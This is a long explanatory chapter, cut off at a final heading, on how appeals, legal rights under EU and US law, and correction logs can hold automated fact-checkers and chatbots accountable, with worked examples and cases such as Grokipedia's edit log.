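An operator can reverse most of the rulings that people appeal against and still leave most errors uncorrected. Suppose an automated fact-checker issues 500 wrong rulings. People appeal against 100 rulings, and the operator reverses 60. The operator can truthfully report a reversal rate of 60%, but even if every reversal was right, it corrected only 60 of the 500 errors, or 12%.

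This correction rate depends on how many wrong rulings people appeal against and how well the operator decides those appeals. Suppose 70 of the 100 appeals were against wrong rulings:

- Share of wrong rulings appealed: 70/500 = 14%
- Share of those reversed: 60/70 = 86%
- Correction rate: 14% × 86% = 12%

Deciding every appeal correctly would raise the correction rate only to 14%. Doubling the number of wrong rulings that are appealed, without improving the decisions, would raise it to 24%. This operator should therefore focus on making appeals easier to file.

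Reversals can also be mistakes. If 5 of the 60 reversals were wrong, the operator corrected 55 errors and introduced 5 new ones, which leaves 450 wrong rulings.

The operator can count its appeals and reversals, but it doesn't know that 500 rulings are wrong. To estimate that number, somebody has to recheck a random sample of all rulings, including those nobody appealed. If 20 of 400 sampled rulings turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. That is 330 to 760 errors among the 10,000 rulings, so 60 sound reversals would give a correction rate between 8% and 18%.

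The people who recheck the sample will disagree about some rulings. In *NewsBench* (2026), a study of AI-written news, experts agreed only moderately about whether claims were true. Fact-checkers then rechecked more than 200 claims that an AI judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. One article, for example, stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. An operator that counted every disagreement with an expert as an error would have overstated the AI's failures. Counting ambiguous cases separately would be better, although the 60% figure combines them with the AI's correct rulings.

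Published reversal rates can also mislead if they include ratings that were removed because the post was corrected. StopFake's *Policy for Corrections* (2024) says that people who contact this Ukrainian fact-checker about a Facebook rating have usually corrected their posts already. StopFake then removes the rating, although its original ruling was right. If an operator counts these cases as successful appeals, its rulings will look less accurate than they are, and its appeals process will look better at finding errors than it is.

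### Who appeals

People appeal when a ruling harms them and they know how to object. Lurie and Mustafaraj found 18 articles about the Reviewed Claims tab published by sites that had it. Almost none came from left-leaning sites, although 14 of those had the tab. Right-leaning sites were already accusing technology companies of bias, which probably made complaining more worthwhile for them.

Rulings that wrongly call a claim true are likely to draw even fewer appeals. The person who made the claim has no reason to appeal, and the readers it misled don't know there is anything to appeal. Even a reader who spots the mistake may not be allowed to appeal. Lead Stories, for example, can't help people who only reposted or shared something.

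Letting more people appeal would help. The Georgian organisation FactCheck.ge lets any interested person send a reasoned objection, which its editorial board considers together with the article's author. But the people who use such a route won't be typical either. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and Wang studied a related button on X that lets users ask for a Community Note. Users' requests were about posts by Democrats more often than the note-writing contributors' own choices were, while contributors more often wrote notes on posts by Republicans. An operator should therefore also recheck a random sample of its rulings. When it reverses one, it should make the same change wherever it gave the same ruling, so that one person's appeal also helps people who never filed one.

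### Bad-faith appeals

Making appeals easier also makes them easier to abuse. A politician's supporters could file thousands of objections to an accurate ruling, much as the Telegram channel described earlier organised votes against an accurate Community Note. If the operator hides a ruling while an appeal is pending, the campaign can keep it from readers during that time, even if every objection is eventually rejected.

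The simplest defence against an organised campaign of appeals is to leave the ruling in place, mark it as disputed, and group all appeals that rely on the same evidence. Answering a thousand copies of one argument then takes no longer than answering one, and the repetition gives the argument no extra weight. The operator should still read the argument, because an organised campaign can be right.

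Meta's one-request limit and seven-day deadline also restrain abuse, but they exclude some honest appeals. If the council published its supplement in April, the library post's author would be too late to appeal a ruling made on 3 March. An operator could avoid this by accepting a late or second appeal if it contains evidence the reviewer hasn't seen.

### Appeals decided by the same model

An operator with thousands of appeals will want a model to decide them. If the operator uses the model that made the ruling, with the same search and instructions, the appeal may repeat the original error. A search that missed the supplement on 3 March will probably miss it again. The AI judge in *NewsBench* also tended to mark claims false when experts considered them valid, and a model with the same bias would uphold too many "false" rulings on appeal.

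A chatbot may reject appeals backed by sound evidence, or it may give way to anyone who sounds confident. An outside auditor can test for both faults by filing appeals whose correct outcome she knows, some with sound evidence and others with none. A good system would accept the first group and reject the second.

The model deciding the appeal should at least receive the appellant's evidence and run a new search. A better process would use a different model, hide the first ruling from it, and have a person decide the cases where the two models disagree. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends that companies separate their appeals unit from the rest of the organisation and let people take unresolved cases to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. That would be too expensive for every dispute with a chatbot, so an operator might reserve it for rulings that many people have seen or that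 carry a penalty.

### Is the right to appeal more important than an explanation?

In *Legible Machines, Contestable Truths*, Shin argues that AI fact-checking has focused too much on explaining rulings and should now let people dispute and change them. In Shin's view, an explanation leaves the reader passive, and an operator becomes accountable only when it has to answer objections. Google's Reviewed Claims tab supports this argument. It linked to both the article and the fact-check, so The Daily Caller could see that they didn't match, but nobody at Google had to respond to objections.

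Shin describes explanation and contestability as interdependent. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) links them more closely by defining contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. By that definition, a system that has an appeals form but gives no reasons isn't contestable. The definition is deliberately narrow and doesn't cover any obligation to respond to the demand, which was missing at Google.

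There is also a practical argument for putting explanation first. In the worked example, people appealed against only 1% of rulings, while every reader could have benefited from a clear account of the evidence. Appeals also favour people with time and an audience, even though the number of closed libraries doesn't depend on who complains. Shin describes AI as a participant in "epistemic negotiation". That is a reasonable description of a dispute over what "closed" means, but a poor description of counting the branches that meet the agreed definition.

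Whether users more urgently need a fuller explanation or a more independent reviewer depends on what a system already provides. Meta's fact-checkers publish articles that users can try to refute, so a more independent reviewer would probably help them more than a longer explanation. Grok's users often need the explanation first. If Grok answers that "reports indicate that only nine closed", the author of the library post can't show that those reports are out of date until she knows which reports they are.

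## Legal rights to reasons, appeals and data

An operator doesn't have to answer the woman who wrote the library post unless a law requires it to. Kekatos and colleagues point out that neither of the EU's main laws on platforms and AI names fact-checking systems. The United States has no comparable federal law. Where rights do exist, they depend on what a ruling leads to, and different rules apply when a platform hides a post, a company stores a false statement about somebody, or a chatbot damages a person's reputation.

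### When a platform acts on a ruling

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires a platform to tell a user why it restricted their post if it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. Restrictions include removing the post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, stopping payments and suspending the account. In the first half of 2025, 99% of decisions were based on the platforms' terms, according to European Commission figures cited in Stieffatre's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*.

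If a platform demotes the library post because a fact-checker rated it false, the statement of reasons has to tell the author:

- what the platform did to the post and, where relevant, for how long
- which facts it relied on
- whether software found the post or made the decision
- which term the post broke, and why
- how she can challenge the decision

The reasons must also be specific enough for her to use those remedies. "Rated false by a fact-checker" is probably too vague, while "Rated false because the council report lists nine closures" gives her something to refute.

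A platform could argue that a demotion is a ranking choice, not a penalty for breaking its terms. This argument looks weak if the platform has published a rule that posts rated false lose reach, since the DSA counts every clause that governs the contract with users as part of the terms. The argument is stronger if the ranking software uses a fact-checker's score as one signal among hundreds.

It is less clear whether Article 17 covers a label applied on its own. The article mentions removal, disabled access and demotion, and a label alone does none of these. But the Commission's public database of statements of reasons lets platforms record "labelled" content as a visibility restriction, so a user could reasonably try asking for a statement.

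Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform. Instagram's help page allowed seven days in 2024, which would seem too short if that were her only route. If her complaint has sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. The platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. This limit applies only to complaints, so software can still make the original ruling and demote the post without human review. Articles 20 and 21 exempt most small companies.

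The DSA doesn't specify how long a person has to spend on a complaint, but the Commission has considered review times in another context. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the Commission's finding that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a verified account, too little to verify anyone's identity. In a minute, a reviewer could open the council report and count nine closures, but would be unlikely to find the supplement.

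According to the journal eucrim, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. These figures cover every kind of restriction, so they don't show how often complaints about fact-checks succeed.

### Taking the dispute outside the platform

Article 21 lets a user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user pays little or nothing. But the body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

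The Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that more than 12,000 were within its scope and that the centre decided over 10,000. The centre could review the disputed content in nearly 3,000 of these, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. Misinformation was among the most common subjects. According to the Commission figures, dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions.

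Like any reversal rates, these don't measure how often platforms are wrong. The number of cases decided without the content is more worrying, because a reviewer who can't see the library post can't compare it with the list of twelve closures. By the end of August 2025, YouTube had supplied no content, and the centre had decided just 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes.

Platforms also often ignore decisions against them. RTÉ reports that by the same date, Meta had carried out roughly 100 decisions to overturn, about half of those it had responded to. TikTok had responded in 20 cases and accepted the decision in half of them.

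The centre may also be unable to help with a fact-check. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the disputes it accepted during the year: removed content, removed pages and groups, suspended accounts, and content that a platform had left up. Demoted posts aren't on the list. The centre doesn't cover X either, so X users would have to look for another certified body.

### Audits and data for researchers

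Under Article 37 of the DSA, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the platform meets its duties under the law, not whether individual rulings are correct. They could, for example, sample demoted posts and check whether the statements of reasons identified the evidence. A fact-checking organisation that only supplies ratings to the platform doesn't have to be audited.

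Article 40 is more useful to outside auditors because it lets them collect data themselves. Marsh and Seiling (2026) distinguish two routes in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, covers data that anyone can see on the platform, which should include Grok's public replies. Article 40(4), fully in effect since October 2025, lets researchers who meet stricter conditions apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. That might include a log of the posts a platform demoted after each ruling.

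Both routes are for research into systemic risks in the EU, such as disinformation, and apply only to very large platforms and search engines. A team could study whether Grok's rulings on election claims change without notice. The library post's author couldn't use Article 40 just to win her own dispute, and nobody could use it to obtain logs from a chatbot company that the Commission hasn't designated.

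X made even the public data hard to get. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The decision covered X's blue check marks, its archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers, not the accuracy of Grok or Community Notes. An article on the German site netzpolitik.org, also titled *Digital Services Act*, reports that X had approved just under 5% of researchers' requests. According to Marsh and Seiling, the access X offered was equivalent to a commercial package costing $5,000 or more a month.

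The Commission's reasoning also helps researchers who study other platforms. The Commission treats a wait of more than two months as undue delay, and it accepts that eligible researchers may scrape public pages (collect them with software) without asking the platform first. For an auditor who wants to save Grok's rulings every day, permission to scrape is probably more useful than waiting for X to process an application.

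On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's revised plan to comply. According to Samuel (2026) in *X's Data Access Remedies*, X promised to stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape in its terms, to speed up vetting, and to provide free access to the API in generous volumes. Samuel doubts that these promises will last, and notes that a tracker of researchers' applications to X had recorded no grants of direct access. Meanwhile, X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, and that the Commission says it will defend its decision.

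### False statements about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. A company normally has a month to respond to a request. If it refuses, the person can complain to a data protection authority.

The count of closed libraries isn't personal data, because it describes a city, but a note on the author's account that she posted false information probably is. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, and a strike for a false post seems similar.

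Chatbots' false statements about people have led to complaints. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI said it could not correct the date. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said that he was convicted of murdering two of his children, alongside correct details about his family and home town. The chatbot stopped repeating the story after OpenAI gave it web search, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model.

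Correcting a language model is difficult because it has no entry for Mr Holmen to edit. An operator can block certain answers or supply better documents, but may still not know whether the error will return. Correction is easier for an automated fact-checker that stores its rulings, at least for those it has already published. The GDPR also requires EU countries to make exceptions for journalism where these are needed to protect free expression. A newspaper's fact-checkers may therefore be exempt from some of these duties, but it is unclear how far the exception would apply to a chatbot.

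Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but it is unlikely to help here. It covers decisions that seriously affect a person and rely on AI systems from a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Fact-checking isn't on the list. If an employer's screening software rejected the author because a fact-checker had called her post false, she could ask the employer to explain the software's part in the decision, but she would have no such claim against the fact-checker.

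Even the claim against the employer may not be available until 2 December 2027. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for these listed uses to that date. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is debatable whether the delay applies to it.

### Fact-check labels in American courts

In the United States, people who object to a ruling have mostly had to sue for defamation, and courts have given fact-checkers a lot of protection. One example is *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2022), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. John Stossel, a journalist with more than a million Facebook followers, posted a video that blamed the 2020 California fires mainly on bad policies. Facebook labelled it "Missing Context" and linked to an article by Climate Feedback, a site run by the French non-profit Science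 Feedback. The article assessed the claim that poor management, not climate change, caused forest fires.

Stossel said he had never made that claim, and the video acknowledges that climate change plays a part. He also sued over a "Partly False" label on a second video. He alleged that views had collapsed after each label and his monthly advertising revenue had fallen by nearly half.

The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the labels were right. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and the judge held that both labels expressed opinions. "Partly False" reflected a "subjective judgment about the accuracy and reliability" of what the video asserted. Legal Newsline's *Judge* quotes her as saying that calling the process a "fact-check" doesn't turn the assessment into a statement of objective fact. She considered even the sentence that Stossel denied saying to be the reviewer's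 interpretation of his video.

The links to Climate Feedback's articles also helped the defendants, because readers could see what the labels were based on. Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations* (2022), calls this another example of how linking to sources can turn a statement into opinion. That gives operators a legal reason to cite evidence.

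Some fact-checks are statements of fact rather than opinions. "Missing Context" is a matter of judgement, but "False. Only nine libraries closed" contains a number that a court could verify. The library post's author would still face an obstacle, because being wrong about a number rarely ruins a person's reputation.

### Defamation by chatbot

The first American judgment for an AI company doesn't settle much, because the case was so weak. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Riehl was suspicious and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, for what Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes as three independent reasons:

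- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and his own experience of the chatbot.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and the court found no basis for awarding any other kind.

The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), had found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026.

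Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, has got further with his lawsuit against Google. He alleges that its AI products falsely told users that he had a criminal record and that women had accused him of sexual assault. Google doesn't claim that these statements are true. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains. She noted that the Georgia court had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence, and that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. The court has not yet decided what effect Google's disclaimers have.

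Starbuck is still far from winning. At this stage, Delaware courts require only that a claim be conceivable. His figure for how many people received false statements, 2,843,917, came from Google's AI. Google objected that he was relying on a system he calls unreliable, but the judge found it possible that the figure was correct.

Two newer suits are closer to the errors a fact-checker makes. Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and X over AI summaries that, he says, stated that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud. The court had found only that he failed to register a securities offering, and he settled the rest without admitting anything. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts these as the eighth and ninth American claims of this kind. The AI allegedly overstated a real document, much as the library ruling treated a count up to September as a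 full-year count.

A Munich court was less receptive to the argument that readers can check for themselves. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had associated two publishers with scams, although none of the cited pages did. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) quotes a report that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and issued a temporary injunction. It seems reasonable that the links gave Google no protection, since they didn't support the accusation, whereas the links in Stossel's case led to articles that explained the labels.

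American companies may also try to rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. The judge in Stossel's case didn't need to decide whether it protected Meta. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues that the law shouldn't cover an accusation that an AI invents, because the company has then helped create the content. His argument seems weaker if a chatbot accurately repeats someone else's false claim.

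### The library ruling under these laws

Suppose the library post's author lives in the EU, and a large platform demotes her post on 3 March after an automated fact-checker rules it false. The platform owes her a statement of reasons that day. She learns from it that the decision is based on the council report, and she has until at least 3 September to complain. If the council publishes its supplement in April, she can still use it in her complaint. Once staff see that the total is twelve, they should restore the post's reach. If they refuse, she can go to a dispute body that handles demotions, and after that to court.

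If the platform instead leaves her post alone and a chatbot answers a stranger's question with "False. Only nine closed," she has almost no legal remedy for the same error.

| Possible right | Demoted post | Chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | Yes, if the platform acted under its terms | No |
| Complaint reviewed by staff | Yes | No, because nobody restricted her post |
| Outside dispute body | Yes, but the decision isn't binding | No |
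| Correction under the GDPR | Possibly, for a strike on her account | Only if the reply is wrong about her |
| Explanation under the AI Act | No | No |
| Defamation claim | Weak | Weak, unless the reply accuses her of something like lying |

Even if she successfully challenges the demotion, the ruling itself might stand. The DSA requires the platform to reverse the restriction, but it doesn't require a separate fact-checking company to withdraw the word "false", or anyone to tell the people who read it in March. In the United States, she would have no general right to reasons or an outside review for either the demotion or the ruling.

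### Could legal duties be used to harass fact-checkers?

Fact-checkers have good reason to worry about lawsuits. Science Feedback had to defend itself in California over two labels, and a small organisation might withdraw a sound ruling to avoid the cost of a defence. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, counted at least six lawyers from three firms on OpenAI's side in the Walters case. The Georgia court was also concerned that developers could not operate a system like ChatGPT at all if they were liable for every mistake, however careful they had been.

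A lawsuit can also win concessions without a judgment. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, and in August Meta settled and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI. His complaint may well have been justified, but other companies could decide it is safer to avoid rulings that upset people with large audiences.

The DSA's duties threaten an outside fact-checker much less than a claim for damages would, because they fall on the platform and most of them arise only after a post loses reach. A fact-checker that publishes its sources has already provided most of the explanation needed. After a warning, Article 23 lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones. A campaign of complaints under these rules couldn't bankrupt a fact-checker, though it could still waste a platform's time.

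This reply is less convincing for defamation and data protection claims, which people can bring against the fact-checker. Laws against suits that aim to silence speech offer some protection. The court struck out Stossel's claim under California's version, which usually makes a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. The EU has a similar directive for cross-border cases, which member states had to put into national law by May 2026.

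A sensible compromise would be to make operators liable mainly when they keep repeating a false and damaging statement after receiving proof that it is wrong. Several of the cases point in this direction. The Munich publishers wrote to Google before they went to court. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had wrongly described as a convicted criminal, gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error and never sued. Walters couldn't claim punitive damages, partly because he hadn't asked for a retraction. Under such a rule, a fact-checker wouldn't be liable for an honest first mistake, however many complaints it received without evidence.

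## Corrections and revision logs

If the author of the library post wins her appeal, the people who read "false" on 3 March will learn that the ruling changed only if the operator announces it. Newspapers print correction notes for this reason. An automated fact-checker issues far more rulings than a newspaper, so it also needs a revision log, a dated list of every version of a ruling or rule with the reason for each change.

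### Corrections, updates and silent revisions

A correction repairs a ruling that was wrong when the operator published it, while an update replaces one that was right then but has become wrong because the facts changed. The "false" ruling in the library case needs a correction, because all twelve branches had closed by 31 December 2025 and the ruling was already wrong on 3 March. If somebody had instead asked whether the city had 28 open libraries, "true" would have been right in March, but the operator would have to update it if a branch reopened in April.

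A new ruling is a correction if the old one was wrong about events that had already happened, even if the evidence was published later. If the council had published its supplement on 6 March, after the old ruling, the new ruling would still be a correction, because the closures had happened months earlier and the system had ruled on a full year with nine months of data. The operator might prefer to call it an update because of the document's later date. The label affects the operator's reputation, since only corrections count against its accuracy.

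A silent revision is a correction or update that the operator doesn't announce. The reversal on 10 March was a silent correction. It gave later readers the right answer but hid the system's mistake.

Chatbots make these definitions harder to apply. If Grok answers one user on 3 March and another on 10 March, both replies stay online. The second reply revises the first only if both questions were about the same claim, and researchers have no agreed test for that. Kekatos and colleagues found that correction as a whole lacks a formal specification. To log its revisions, an operator would first have to group its rulings by claim.

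### What the fact-checkers' codes require

Two codes set rules on corrections for professional fact-checkers. The *Code of Standards* binds members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN). *The commitments of the Code of Principles* contains the detailed criteria of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), whose general commitments the first section described.

| Subject | European code | International code |
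|---|---|---|
| Marking a correction | A note in the same publication, except for typographical, grammatical or stylistic errors | Open and transparent correction, in no set format |
| Explaining the error | Required if the error is substantial | Not required |
| Adding new information | Requires an update note | Not mentioned |
| Reaching earlier readers | Same format and channels as the original, if the error is substantial | As far as possible |
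| Public record of corrections | The past year when an organisation applies, two years when it renews | Not required |

The European code counts an error as substantial if it fundamentally changes the conclusions, or if the organisation clearly departed from its own methods. The error in the library ruling would qualify, so a member would have to explain how it came to rely on an incomplete report. Some IFCN signatories promise more than the international code requires. Dubawa, a Nigerian fact-checker, promises in its *Corrections Policy* to explain what prompted a change, why it made the change and when.

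Neither network normally intervenes when a member refuses to correct a particular article. EFCSN examines complaints about a single publication only when they involve a significant breach of its code. IFCN's *Our Complaints Policy* leaves specific complaints to the signatory and any press regulator in its country. IFCN can suspend a signatory that violates the code, but it doesn't act as an appeals body.

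The codes also bind only organisations that choose to join, and they were written for newsrooms. ANN Verify, a small service that has applied to IFCN, promises a public correction log that nobody can delete. In June 2026 the log was empty, and ANN Verify's *IFCN Principle 5 · Open & Honest Corrections* gives readers no way to confirm that entries would be permanent.

### How European fact-checkers correct themselves

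Most European fact-checkers have a corrections policy, but their correction notes often explain little. Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026), in *Beyond compliance*, examined the websites of all 62 EFCSN members. They found 490 corrections published between 1 January 2024 and 15 October 2025 and studied a random sample of 299. Three coders recorded where each notice appeared, what kind of change it described, whom it held responsible and whether it gave a cause. The coders' agreement score was 0.709, where 1 would be perfect, and they read many of the sites in machine translation.

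| What the coders recorded | Share of the 299 corrections |
|---|---|
| Changed the verdict or its methodological basis | 18.7% |
| Made a minor factual change or addition | 57.1% |
| Fixed typing or style | 21.4% |
| Gave both the wrong and the right information | 46.2% |
| Explained the cause | 42.4% |
| Gave no explanation of the cause | 37.5% |
| Didn't identify who was responsible | 66.2% |
| Appeared within 24 hours of the original | 36.8% |
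| Appeared after seven days or more | 26.1% |

Visibility was somewhat better. Every correction in the sample appeared with the original article, and about half were labeled at both the top and bottom of the page. (The paper reports this group as 166 cases and as 50.5%, but 166 of 299 is 55.5%.) Another 24.1% were labeled only at the bottom, where a reader who stops after the verdict would miss the label.

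The figures on explanation may look worse than they should, because the code requires an account of what went wrong only for substantial errors. Those made up 56 of the 299, and Brautović and colleagues don't report how many of them included such an account. The confusion between corrections and updates is harder to excuse. The paper reports no clear distinction in 79% of corrections, although its count of 49 is 79% of the 62 organisations. Either way, an outsider trying to count a fact-checker's mistakes would often be unable to separate them from its updates.

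The number of published corrections doesn't measure accuracy either. Nineteen of the 62 organisations published none in the period. Over a longer span, CORRECTIV in Germany published 231 corrections for 2,232 fact-checks, while Polígrafo in Portugal published 4 for 11,563. CORRECTIV's rate is about 300 times as high, but its journalists are very unlikely to make mistakes 300 times as often. They probably publish more corrections of small mistakes. An empty correction log should likewise raise the suspicion that an automated fact-checker is not publishing its corrections.

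Brautović and colleagues conclude that standards bodies don't systematically supervise how members correct errors, so practice depends on each organisation's culture. They infer this from the uneven results and didn't study the assessors' work directly. The inference is plausible, because outside assessment under the European code happens mainly when members join or renew. They recommend a mandatory format for correction notes, with the date, the type of error, the responsible party and a short explanation.

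### What a log entry should contain

An automated fact-checker's log would need those four items and several more. The operator in the library case could have written these two entries, which are the third and sixth in its log:

| Field | Entry 3 | Entry 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 09:14 | 10 March 2026, 16:40 |
| Kind | First ruling | Correction of entry 3 |
| Old text | None | "False. Only nine libraries closed in 2025." |
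| New text | "False. Only nine libraries closed in 2025." | "True. Twelve libraries closed in 2025." |
| Reason | A user asked about the post | The council report stops at September. The system had found the supplement but dropped it, because it ranked ninth and the model could read only eight documents. |
| Evidence | Council report, with the hash of a saved copy | Council report and supplement, with both hashes |
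| Made by | Model version 4.1, without human review | A staff reviewer, after an appeal by the post's author |
| People who saw the old version | None | 6,200, of whom the operator notified 4,900 |

The log has to keep the old text in full, because an operator that paraphrases its own mistake may soften it. The "made by" field helps auditors find related errors. If a new model version reversed the library ruling, it may have reversed thousands of others on the same day, and an auditor could search the log for entries with the same cause. The number of people who saw the old version shows how serious the error was, although outsiders have to trust the operator's count.

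A reason can be accurate but too vague to use, such as "Improved accuracy", which would fit every entry. The reason in entry 6 identifies a document and a limit on how many documents the model could read, so another user can work out whether the same limit affected a ruling about her.

### ClaimReview

ClaimReview, which the Duke Reporters' Lab, Google and others developed in 2015, is the closest thing to a standard format for such data. It lets a fact-checker add machine-readable labels to a web page, including the claim, rating, publisher, date and address of the full article. It is part of Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages.

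ClaimReview works well for finding a ruling, but it is a poor way to follow how that ruling changes. When a newspaper changes a rating from "false" to "true", it normally overwrites the old label. Schema.org has fields for corrections and the date of the last modification, but publishers can leave them empty. An automated fact-checker could name its company in the author field, which expects a person or organisation, but it would have no dedicated field for the model version.

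In June 2025, Google announced that it would stop showing ClaimReview labels in its main search results, which gives publishers less reason to add them. It continued to support the format in Fact Check Explorer, a separate tool for searching fact-checks. An auditor can still collect ratings through that tool every day and compare them, which would reveal a changed rating but not the reason for the change.

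### Grokipedia's edit log

On Grokipedia, an AI system keeps its own edit history. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, launched this machine-written rival to Wikipedia on 27 October 2025. Its articles have been labelled as fact-checked by Grok, with the time of the check. Readers can't edit articles, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects.

At first, Grokipedia had no feature for viewing past edits, as PolitiFact reported in November 2025. Researchers could get some of the history by querying the site's software directly. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) used this method to collect 13,116 suggestions on 4,730 pages, with Grok's response to each, from the first four weeks. Only 104 of them are dated 4 to 13 November. xAI may have restricted suggestions during those days, or the system may have recorded them late, in which case the timestamps don't show when people made the suggestions.

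Grokipedia later added a public log of suggestions for each article and a live page listing recent edits across the site. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes that the review process has changed repeatedly since launch. The most revealing changes came in spring 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026) reconstructed them from outside in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*.

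Entries in the edit log changed after they were recorded. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism had saved edit records in the first months, and many edits it had recorded as accepted later appeared as rejected. The probable cause was a mass rewrite of articles on 14 March. Each suggestion was tied to a particular passage, and when the rewrite removed that passage, the software marked the suggestion as rejected, with the error message "Highlighted section not found." The Tow Center's copy shows ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include their contents.

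This looks more like careless programming than a cover-up, but an auditor would still conclude from the log that Grok had refused nine corrections it had actually made. She could discover the mistake only because somebody outside the company had kept a copy.

DiResta and Robertson also found that the reviews had stopped. Across 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits, they found no decision later than about 25 April. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok approved twelve suggestions on 24 April, and everything users submitted afterwards stayed "in review". By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, and the company had made no announcement.

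In a frozen article, the text stays the same while the facts change, which is the reverse of a silent revision. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, several users suggested adding this to its article, but the article did not change. A log with no new entries could mean either that the system checked the article and found nothing to change or that nobody was checking. The log should therefore also record checks that led to no change.

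Grokipedia has since become active again. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti*, a Turkish report, says that Grok accepted a test edit from The Verge adding a video game's release date. Grok had rechecked the article on Barack Obama two days earlier, but hadn't checked the one on Honolulu for about seven months. On 30 September 2026 the company released version 0.3, and ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) describes a redesigned live page that shows a larger number of recent edits at once. Readers can again watch Grok's changes as they happen. It isn't clear whether the company has restored the labels on the older edits, and the new page doesn't prevent the company from altering the log again.

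### Archived copies as a check on edits

Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine store dated copies of public pages, so outsiders can find edits that an operator left out of its log. An auditor uses software to compare the text of two copies of a page, then looks for a log entry that explains each difference. If the copies from 1 March and 12 March differ and the log has no entry between those dates, the auditor has found an unlogged edit.

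DiResta and Robertson used the same method to test whether Grokipedia kept changing its articles while the visible queue was stalled. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the body text. If the sample were random, this would mean, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 0.6% of all pages had changed. It wasn't random, because archives tend to copy popular pages more often, but those pages are also the most likely to need edits, so the result is good evidence of a freeze. Archived copies also helped to date the failure of the live page, which worked on 12 January and returned an error on 5 March.

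Comparing archived copies can't reveal an edit that the operator made and reversed between one copy and the next. A site can also ask an archive not to copy it, or block the archive's software.

Archives are much worse at preserving chatbot replies. They copy pages by following links, whereas a chatbot writes its reply only after someone asks a question. A private chat has no public address to copy. Grok's public replies on X do have addresses, but X restricts what visitors can see without an account, and an archive would have to find each reply among millions. Even a saved reply has no later version to compare it with, since the next person gets a new reply at a new address. Someone has to save each reply as it appears, or the operator has to keep a log that it can't quietly rewrite.

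### How a tamper-evident log works

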